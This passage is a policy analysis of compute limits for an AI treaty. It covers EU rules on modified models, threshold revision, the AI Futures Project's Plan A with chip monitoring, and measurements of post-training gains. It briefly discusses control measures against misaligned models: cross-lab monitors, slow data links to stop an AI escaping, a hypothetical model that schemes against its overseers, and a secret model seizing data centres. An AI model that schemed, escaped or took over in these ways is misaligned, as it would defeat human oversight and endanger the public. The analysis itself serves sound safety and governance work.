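The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Its *General FAQ* explains that such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a company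 that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The rule does not apply to the original developer. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, any fine-tuning the developer does later counts as part of the same model's life, so its existing duties continue.

One-third is a very high threshold. The largest post-training share that Heim and Koessler knew of for a general model was about 14%, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used about a ninth of the compute that would trigger the rule. The fallback figure for systemic-risk models, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 33 times MIRI's limit on post-training and more than three times its cap on training a whole new model. The Commission wanted to spare the many companies that make small changes, and the rule is a sensible way to decide who must file paperwork. But as a treaty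 limit on post-training, it would permit almost everything a violator might want to do.

### What the EU's experience suggests about revision

In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework for adjusting the compute threshold. The study does not represent the Commission's position. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They would also raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the lower figure was catching too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They suggest reviews twice a year, with extra ones after a breakthrough, and prefer a permanent expert body that follows developments continuously.

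They give reasons for moving the threshold in either direction. It could be lowered as algorithms become more efficient, or raised if society adapts to AI or regulators cannot examine all the models above it. This last reason is a strong one, because their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 put the number of models that would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP at anywhere from 25 to about 2,000. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many old models. When dangerous abilities become cheaper to reach, they would rather use other regulatory tools.

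One of their options sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, and Cohere similarly suggests singling out models in the top percentiles of regularly updated tests. Relative measures like these are reasonable for choosing which models to examine. But a prohibition tied to the largest training run would raise the cap as runs grew, even if more efficient methods meant that the cap should fall. Some model will always be the largest or the best, however safe or dangerous the whole group is, so neither measure can locate D, the compute at which danger begins.

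Erben and colleagues also describe how the approach could fail. If developers kept improving a fixed base model through low-compute post-training, capability could rise with almost no increase in total compute, and the threshold would stop working. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. The later finding that gains come increasingly from post-training is at least a partial sign, but it does not show that developers have stopped training new base models.

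The Commission has been slower than the framework recommends. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April it had not committed to any change, though experts and EU governments had asked for one. The threshold dates from 2023, and a single regulator with clear legal authority had not changed it in more than two years. Rival states would probably find it harder to agree on a change. Most of the pressure in Europe was also to raise the threshold, and asking developers to accept a cut would be less popular.

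### What frequent revision does to the margin

Revising the cap can reduce a treaty's margin in one respect. If the parties cut the cap at every review to cancel the latest improvements in methods, the margin only has to cover the growth in A between reviews. If A grows threefold a year, it reaches 3 with annual reviews, 1.7 with reviews every six months and 1.2 with reviews every two months, which is roughly the pace Heim and Koessler recommend. Any delay between a discovery and the cut adds to these figures.

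The cuts cannot continue for long, though. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell threefold a year would drop below 10²² in a little over four years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as limits fall, governments will keep control of known data centres and new chips, but hidden chips will become too hard to find. Satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. An adjustable cap therefore provides time, but it still needs limits on research or some other way to slow the improvement in methods.

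More frequent reviews do not shrink G, because a state could wait until reviewers had approved a model and then secretly improve a copy the following week. The reviewers have to allow for such improvements when they set the cap. They can do this better by applying post-training to the models they test, but only if their results come close to what a determined violator would achieve.

### Testing after the model exists

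The main objection to this approach is that testing comes after training. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the parties can lower the limit for future runs, but the model and its copies remain. A violator could post-train a model built under the earlier, higher limit, so P in the formula should be the highest limit that has ever applied, unless states can recall the models trained under it. Raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP and then lowering it again could leave the margin ten times smaller than it was before the increase.

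States would then have to control how people run such models, and according to *The Closing Window* (2026), that would mean monitoring even small clusters that can run them.

Some models can be recalled. Miotti and Wasil would require states to prepare emergency plans, such as cutting off online access to a dangerous model, and they suggest information-security rules for developers above 10²¹ FLOP. A developer can delete a model's weights if they have never left a few secure data centres, but nobody can delete every copy once the weights have been published or stolen. An adjustable limit therefore makes most sense alongside a ban on publishing the weights of models near the limit until evaluators have finished testing them, although such a ban would greatly hinder open research.

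Supporters can reply that tests on smaller models give warning. If states raise the limit in small steps and test models at each one, dangerous abilities should appear in weak form before they become serious. Inspectors can also look for early signs within a single training run by testing the model part-way through.

How much warning this gives depends on what the test measures. Suppose evaluators train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, apply the best post-training they have, and find no dangerous ability. That result supports keeping the limit at 10²⁴, as long as a violator's post-training could be no better than the evaluators'. It does not by itself justify raising the limit to 10²⁵, because nobody has tested a model of that size. To justify that, evaluators also need to know how far short of danger the smaller model fell and how quickly the relevant ability grows with compute.

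Some abilities grow suddenly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, and tests on its smaller versions would have given little hint of the jump. Raising the limit in smaller steps reduces this danger but takes longer, because each step needs a full round of testing. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes three tenfold steps or ten doublings.

Testing smaller models also gives no warning of a new post-training method that works on models already in use. Using the method would not require a new training run, so no change in the limit would prompt a test. Evaluators could retest old models whenever methods improved, as the MIRI draft allows for models trained under its limits. By the time they did, the method might have spread as widely as the models, and lowering the limit on new training would do nothing about either.

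## The case for higher limits with control over chips

The proposals described so far try to hold training below some level, whether fixed in advance or adjusted after each round of tests. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that holding models back creates its own danger, because the weaker the lawful models are, the more a government gains by cheating. Their scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes year by year how the United States and China might let supervised projects advance and rely instead on knowing where the chips are. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Without a deal, it would expect superintelligence in 2030; in the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

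### What the two countries would allow

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, summarizes the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the US government concludes that it can't slow down alone without handing China the lead, so it proposes joint regulation. China agrees, partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. After a temporary shutdown, companies resume training stronger models in the early 2030s, in monitored data centres and under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at models about as able as the best human experts and put great numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. They go further only once they trust the result, which in the story happens around 2040. Thomas Larsen,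 a co-author, spoke in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

The ceiling limits what a model can do, so it has no direct counterpart in FLOP. MIRI's draft needs separate limits for new training and post-training. Under a capability ceiling, a supervised company could presumably do as much of either as it liked, provided the finished model stayed below the ceiling. Inspectors would judge the model after the company had improved it, so nobody would have to guess G, the gain from post-training, for declared work. But inspectors would have to measure capability reliably, and MIRI chose a compute cap largely because it doubted that anyone could predict capability in time.

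Plan A also treats research very differently from MIRI, which would restrict it. Companies must publish their training methods but keep their models' weights secret. The AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from larger training runs and as little as possible from better methods, since governments can guard chips but have great trouble containing ideas. Companies have less reason to pay for new discoveries if rivals can copy every one. A reader argued that the company that finds a method first would still profit. Another reader said one of Plan A's authors had already conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in research must come from regulators, not from transparency alone.

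### How many chips could stay hidden

The deal depends on finding the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control new supply by placing inspectors there. They would find chips already sold by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. The chips would then move to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could visit. In Alexander's account, the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way, and the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

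Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, give a similar figure of about 99% for the share of AI computing power in data centres large enough to declare, so it isn't an independent check on the 98.5%. They put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion and say it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

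The team's more detailed estimate is that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The central estimate is about 0.5%. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the AI Futures Project gives the hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide. That is 0.25% of the total, half the central estimate. If the hidden share were 1.5%, which is what is left after Alexander's 98.5%, the project would have 3 million, six times as many. The branch is therefore a middling case, and a safety margin should allow for a worse one.

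Even so, the authors expect the hidden project to be slow. One reader worked out from the scenario that it would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies would otherwise have done in about one. An author replied that progress depends heavily on compute. About half of the 200 million chips were going to AI research before the deal, and the hidden project has roughly one two-hundredth of that half. If progress depended only on compute, the project would need about 200 years to do one year of the field's work. It takes much less time in the scenario because published methods help it.

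### Why a low limit may reward cheating

The authors object to a long halt mainly because they think the agreement would probably break down in the end. They also think a halt could reward cheating, a point one of them made in reply to a reader who wanted governments to destroy the chip industry. In Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage, because the lawful models would already match the best human experts and exist in huge numbers. A small project that secretly trained a weaker model would have wasted its money. After a long halt, the same project might be the only one in the world making progress.

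One scenario is set in 2040, ten years after the world halted AI development. Talks on how to restart it safely have stalled. Meanwhile, a secret project has improved its methods by a factor of ten to a hundred and is a few years from automating AI research. Superintelligence would likely follow soon after.

A tenfold to hundredfold gain over ten years means 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, far below the historical estimate of threefold a year, which would compound to about 59,000-fold over a decade. The lower rate is reasonable for a small team that cannot consult outsiders and has few chips for experiments, but no one has observed such a team, and the danger of a halt depends heavily on how fast it would work. The tenfold to hundredfold gain is A in the margin formula. If G were 10, as in the earlier example, a ten-year halt would need a 100- to 1,000-fold margin above the strongest model that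 the violator could obtain.

This argument counts against freezing the best lawful models for a long time. It matters much less for whether a cap on new training should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI would leave existing models in use, and dozens of them were trained with more compute than either cap allows. A cheater would have to beat those models to gain a lead, so the lower cap would hardly increase the reward for cheating. The reward would grow under either cap because the best lawful models would no longer be improving.

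One author's personal estimate of the chance of a great future is 95% with ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% with ten years of harsh compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% figure assumes competent governments, which explains much of the gap between it and the 50% figure. The author prefers Plan A because stronger models could do a great deal of safety research, so a shorter delay with their help might reduce the risk more than a longer one without it.

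### When the cheat starts from a lawful model

The argument so far assumes that the hidden project trains its own model. A violator could instead obtain a copy of a lawful model and improve it in secret. Suppose that a secret project can either train a new model with the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP or improve a copied one by a factor of ten. The table uses these illustrative figures to compare the two routes under a low and a high lawful frontier.

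| Route taken by the violator | Best lawful model at 10²⁵ FLOP | Best lawful model at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model | 10²⁶, ten times ahead | 10²⁶, ten times behind |
| Improves a copy of the best lawful model | 10²⁶, ten times ahead | 10²⁸, ten times ahead |

On the first route, raising the limit puts the violator behind instead of ahead, as the paper argues. On the second, the violator stays ten times ahead whatever the limit is, because the lead is G × A. The higher limit also leaves the violator's model a hundred times further along in absolute terms. If capability becomes dangerous anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP, the violator can reach that point under the higher limit but not under the lower one.

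Whether this counts against Plan A depends on the danger in question. If a government is worried about falling behind a rival, a high lawful frontier helps on the first route and does no harm on the second. If the worry is that a sufficiently capable AI would escape human control, the absolute level of capability matters, and a high frontier makes the second route much worse.

Counting chips does little to prevent secret post-training, because a hidden cluster of 500,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero in about twelve minutes. Plan A therefore guards against it mainly by keeping the weights inside the licensed sites. Astral Codex Ten describes data links so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and searches of everyone who enters or leaves. The designers meant these measures chiefly to stop an AI from escaping, but they would also hinder theft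 by a government.

The authors do not expect perfect security. One author estimates that about 90% of the models' weights would stay protected if all research were public, 99% if a select group of auditors saw the research and passed on only what mattered for safety, and 99.9% if the auditors reported almost nothing. The same author thinks about 38% of all progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form under full transparency, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. The authors accept the greater leakage because outsiders can check safety decisions only if they know what the companies are doing. This tradeoff may be good against a covert project that trains from scratch, because it would still lack chips. It is worse against post-training, because a single stolen copy may be enough and the methods for improving it are public.

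A covert project could also try distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the lawful models. This would not require theft, since in Alexander's account people everywhere can use those models. One member of the team expects monitoring to make it very hard to use them secretly for AI research. That seems plausible for a project that needs their help every day, but distillation can require much less use. The project would also have a much better model to learn from than it would under a halt.

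A critic of full transparency warned that published techniques might make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, excessively dangerous. This is a serious problem for a safety margin. Plan A would keep the weights of new models secret, so the strongest published model would still be the one available when the deal began, much as under MIRI's treaty. But the methods for improving that model would keep getting better in public, and a state using them would already have the weights and could have hundreds of thousands of hidden chips. Both plans leave existing open-weight models available as a starting point, but MIRI's restrictions on research would at least slow the growth of G.

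### Whether anyone could tell when to stop

Plan A also needs governments to recognise the level at which they should pause. It sets that level at the highest capability at which people could still control a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. It predicts that control will work up to about the level of the best human experts. In the data centres, models from other companies and countries would watch each system and pass anything suspicious to human monitors, while other teams tried to break the defences. When a reader doubted that this would hold, an author replied that if it did not, the countries would have to pause at a lower level where control would work.

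This rule covers a model inside a licensed site. A copy elsewhere has no monitors and may have had further training, so control inside the site does not show that the copy is safe. Allowing for a secret copy would mean pausing far enough below the highest controllable level to cover whatever capability a violator could add. The capability ceiling therefore needs a margin too, which the rule does not provide. This margin would be especially hard to set near the level of human experts, where a modest improvement might be enough to automate AI research.

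The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry also doubted that officials would notice trouble in time. In an imagined example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a data set that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has become smarter, but the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias and ocean wildlife, opens talks with its Indian counterpart. Before the talks make progress, European and American companies copy the technique. A month later, models using it show signs of being more inclined to scheme against their overseers, and reversing its spread now requires a deal among world leaders. The critic thought such rules could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

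The story is invented, but no one in it has to act in bad faith, and the gap between test results and real performance is well documented. Plan A has one useful safeguard, which is that both countries raise the ceiling together, so it should stay where it is if either refuses. The Indian model avoids this safeguard because it never appears to have crossed the ceiling. Post-training is a likely source of such changes, since developers can apply it to a model that inspectors have already approved.

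### Replies from people who prefer a halt

The same critic thinks Plan A is more vulnerable to secret projects than a halt. In the critic's version of a halt, governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that make advanced chips. Rebuilding the industry would then take ten to twenty years, which would leave time to revive a broken agreement. Hidden chips would wear out after about five years, and no one could replace them. The critic thinks spies would have an over 70% chance of discovering a covert project, and that bombing would follow.

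In a world without advanced chips or robots, a smarter AI would also have less to work with, and its owner would have to build an industrial base in plain sight before gaining much power. Under Plan A, huge data centres, robot factories and drone armies already exist, and a secret model might find a way to take them over. This counts against the argument that growth makes a hidden project small by comparison, because the same growth gives the project more to capture.

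Another reader objected that fear of AI doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If two governments believe AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still gain by secretly going a little above it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. Neither side offered evidence. The dispute matters for both plans, because Plan A also assumes that each government expects the other to cheat if it can.

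The claim that a halt rewards cheating more than Plan A does rests on a comparison by the AI Futures Project, which regards the question as open. Its reply described dismantling the chip industry as "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure". The member who wrote the reply thought it wasn't obvious which way the comparison would go, even though the team has modelled AI progress and hidden sites. Another member said the team's intuitions about covert projects differed while they were writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

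A compromise would slow AI mainly by restricting the supply of chips, while researchers kept improving their methods. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and an author counted it among about five plans that compete with Plan A. The compromise would leave fewer chips to misuse if the agreement failed. But the compute available to lawful projects would grow more slowly, so a hidden project would fall behind more slowly than under Plan A, and methods would keep improving for everyone.

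Other readers worried that restrictions on chips could fail. If researchers found and published a much more efficient way to learn, someone might build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. One reader wanted security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods, and Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. An author replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow such research, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risk. Someone else pointed out that mutual inspection would give both governments the efficient method, which each could then run in secret. No margin in FLOP could cover a discovery of that size. The authors think the evidence so far makes such a discovery unlikely, because sudden improvements that work with little compute have been rare.

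### If the agreement breaks down

The team thinks a collapse of the agreement is a greater risk than a successful secret project. One member estimates a 50% chance that the deal ends or seriously weakens within ten years. Another estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the lawful ones in that period or is on course to do so. The team also estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project builds AI matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Alexander cites as precedents for collapse the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran. He argues that a long halt would probably end before anyone had made good use of the time, whereas a deal that allowed faster progress might solve the main problems before it ended.

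The fear that the deal will collapse supports a higher limit only if the models trained under it do enough good before the deal ends. If they don't, the higher limit leaves the parties worse off, because a race would restart from models as good as the best human experts, with far more chips in the world. The proposed answer to the extra chips is to place new data centres where a rival could easily destroy them. The American ones would go to Mongolia and the Chinese ones to Canada, and each owner would wreck its own machines before the rival could seize them. Both countries would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips agreed in advance.

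Destroying the data centres would not erase what companies had published in the meantime. A government that had kept a copy of a top-expert model could also post-train it on its reserve chips with no inspectors present. If a halt had failed instead, the same government would have to start from models several years older.

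## How much capability post-training adds

The margin depends on G, the compute-equivalent gain from post-training, but none of the proposals starts from a measured value for it. The most important recent improvement is teaching models to reason at length. The best estimate is that this was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute, but the same researchers' estimates range from 1 to 100 times, depending on the model and the test.

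### Turning a test score into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of a post-training improvement as follows. A researcher trains a model with compute C and records its score on a test, then applies the improvement and records the new score. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute that an unimproved model would have needed to reach the new score. The gain is C′ / C.

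The third step is the hard one, because usually nobody has trained the larger model. Researchers fill the gap with a curve that relates compute to score. One of the paper's cases concerns verifiers, which are models that grade proposed answers to maths problems so that a system can submit the best one. A verifier that had learned only from whether final answers were right gave a score of 52%. With about 200 times more pretraining compute, the same approach gave 72%. When people instead checked every step of the reasoning that the verifier learned from, the smaller model's score rose by 8 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 20 points correspond to a factor of 200, and 8 points correspond to

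C′ / C = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Checking each step therefore improved performance on this test about as much as using eight times the compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, although people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps first.

Davidson and colleagues gave a lower bound on the gain when the data did not support fitting a curve. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier to pick the best of 100 answers beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had used 26 times more compute, so the verifier was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in compute.

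These estimates can be badly wrong. If extra compute hardly raises the score on a test, the formula gives an enormous gain for even a modest improvement. For Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on maths and science papers, the straight-line estimate was 12 on a science test and 1,200,000 on a maths test, with the same fine-tuning and the same method of voting among its answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high. A gain of 10 on one test also doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with ten times the compute, because more pretraining tends to help with almost everything, while many post-training improvements help with one kind of task.

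### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to improvements that other researchers had published and sorted them into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | Gain in compute terms | One-off training cost, as share of original | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
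| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Software that lets the model try out and revise code | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A verifier picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned maths and science papers | Over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on science | 10% | Unchanged |

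Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

The study ran no experiments and took each estimate from a single paper, whose researchers had an incentive to choose tests that favored their technique. The largest model in the step-by-step prompting comparison had too little training data for its size, which inflated the gain from prompting, and newer models gained much less. The highest estimates also tend to apply to the narrowest range of tasks. Judged by human preference, one set of improvements to how well a model follows instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the compute, but the same changes did not improve results on many standard language tests.

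A violator would combine several improvements, and the 2023 data are little help in estimating the total gain. Multiplying the figures for step-by-step prompting and a verifier would give a factor of more than 230. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several improvements serve the same task, but few papers had tested improvements both separately and together. They recommended that companies keep a "safety buffer" by acting before a model reaches the level the company considers hazardous, because someone might improve the model later. A treaty margin applies the same idea to training compute.

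Most of these techniques are now ordinary practice, so an estimate of the dangerous level D based on models released in 2026 already includes the 2023 gains. The safety margin then depends on how much a violator could add to a model that already has good post-training.

### The gain from learning to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) is the main attempt to express o1's improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Using this curve, it estimated that a conventional model would need about nine times the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model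 from which OpenAI probably developed o1, to match o1's score.

Epoch repeated the exercise with two mathematics tests and several other OpenAI models, then with two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

Part of the gain comes from the model writing much longer answers, which uses more compute each time it runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. It found that they contributed about equally, so if the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for roughly threefold. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord concludes from the same Claude data that most of the gain came from longer answers. He compares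 Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor at equal answer length and finds it only slightly better. Epoch's comparison counts some extra length as a benefit of training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking.

A violator would use both, so the disagreement does not change G much, but it does affect what the violator can do with the result. Extended thinking made Claude's answers 10 to 20 times longer. A state could manage that for a few hard questions, but running thousands of automated researchers all day would take a lot of chips, which are harder to hide. This obstacle is shrinking, though. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the cost of running a model to reach a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths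 problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the cost in money fell about threefold.

Epoch calls its estimate of the gain highly uncertain. It had few data points, some models may have seen the test questions in training, and it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Improvements in OpenAI's pretraining methods between the models on the curve also probably biased the estimate downward. They make extra compute look more productive than it was, so a smaller increase seems enough to match o1.

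There is some indirect evidence that post-training adds a lot of capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Reasoning models appeared at roughly that time, but so did many other changes, and the timing alone doesn't show which of them caused the speedup.

### What the training costs

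Three developers have disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate what they spent on reinforcement learning. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), except the lower DeepSeek figure, which is based on the chip-hours already described.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Reinforcement learning compute | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10²³ or 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.75% or about 20% |
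| Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4 | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% |

The lower DeepSeek estimate is at MIRI's proposed limit on post-training, and the higher one is six times that limit. Epoch's higher estimate assumes that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during training, at a cost of about $1 million. DeepSeek later published its costs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company spent the equivalent of $294,000 on R1, about 5% of the roughly $6 million it had spent on the base model. At the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch uses elsewhere, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, which fits well with the 100,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero.

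The chips' speed also makes the lower estimate much more likely to be right. If DeepSeek's chips were as fast as H100s, 100,000 hours at full half-precision speed would total only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30% of full speed, which Epoch assumed for Nvidia's run, the total would be 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. With the amount of compute in the lower estimate, R1 scored about as well as o1 on standard tests.

The Nvidia and Microsoft figures leave out much of the work behind those models because they exclude the compute that went into the teacher models. Before reinforcement learning, both companies fine-tuned on worked solutions written by other reasoning models. Nvidia used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. This is a problem for a treaty that leaves strong reasoning models in use, since developers could train on their outputs in the same way. Microsoft's reinforcement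 learning run used less than a hundredth of the 10²² FLOP below which the MIRI draft requires no approval.

The largest companies use far more compute for post-training, but they rarely disclose how much. OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, a figure that almost certainly counts only reinforcement learning. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had received as much reinforcement learning compute as pretraining compute. That November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training's share of compute in 2026 is therefore a guess, but the old rule of thumb that fine-tuning takes 1% as much compute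 as pretraining no longer holds for frontier models.

If frontier companies now use as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, a violator who wants to match them would need a run large enough for inspectors to find. But the first gains from reinforcement learning take very little compute, so a state could add some capability in secret without matching them. How much it could add depends on how quickly the returns fall as compute grows.

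### Returns to more reinforcement learning

The largest published experiments are in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, training it on maths problems and testing it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. For a fixed model and fixed training data, the score followed an S-shaped curve:

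R(C) = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^b)

Here R(C) is the score after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting score and Rmax is the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000, and the real scores followed the prediction closely.

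This could let an inspector use short test runs to forecast what a longer run would achieve. These forecasts apply only to the same method and to problems like those in the training set. Some methods that did better at small budgets did worse at large ones, so an inspector who chooses a method from short trials can pick the wrong one and underestimate what a violator could reach by training for longer.

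Ord tried to compare reinforcement learning with other uses of compute from charts OpenAI had published. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the compute o1 used to think when answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%, about twice the gain. By this measure, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The curve for o3 is similar, rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute that begins with o1's training.

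Earlier studies had estimated that 1,000 times more thinking is worth about 100 times more pretraining. Ord combines these results and arrives at an educated guess that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Since 100 is the cube root of a million, his guess gives a rough exchange rate for the margin. If a violator applies k times as much reinforcement learning as the model's developer did, the extra gain is about

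k^(1/3)

Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise G by a factor of 2.2, and a hundred times as much would raise it by a factor of 4.6. If this holds, it would help a treaty, because an intelligence agency that underestimated a secret cluster's compute tenfold would be wrong about G by only about a factor of two.

In its 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's argument but not this number. The charts contain few points, and outsiders don't know the details of how they were produced. Better algorithms can also change the slope. The best method tested by Khatri and colleagues has more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used, though the tests were at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of training costs. Doubling the slope changes the exponent from one-third to two-thirds, so ten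 times as much reinforcement learning would add a factor of 4.6 instead of 2.2. The gap between these estimates widens as the violator's lead in compute grows, and nobody has measured the slope for a current frontier model.

Ord also predicted in November 2025 that gains requiring relatively little compute would end after another tenfold or hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, because companies would then be using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A secret project would run out of these gains sooner, because a run a hundred times larger than DeepSeek's would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times MIRI's cap on training a new model. But his prediction is about scaling up roughly the same methods, and a better method could raise G without extra chips.

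### Whether the base model sets a ceiling

If reinforcement learning can only bring out what a base model already knows, G has an upper limit that inspectors might be able to estimate. Researchers can test this by letting the base model try each problem many times. If it eventually solves everything that the trained model solves, training has made success more likely without adding new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that base models match or beat their trained versions when both get enough attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite after longer training. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 chip-hours, after which it rivalled larger models on some tests and used solution strategies that they had not seen in the base model.

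Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested two mid-sized open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained both on 48,000 maths problems and counted how many test problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model usually did better than its base version on a single attempt but worse over 1,024, especially in maths. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, where the base models rarely succeeded, both trained models solved more problems over 1,024 attempts. Qwen's score rose from 34% to 51% over 1,024 attempts and from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt, while Gemma's single-attempt score fell.

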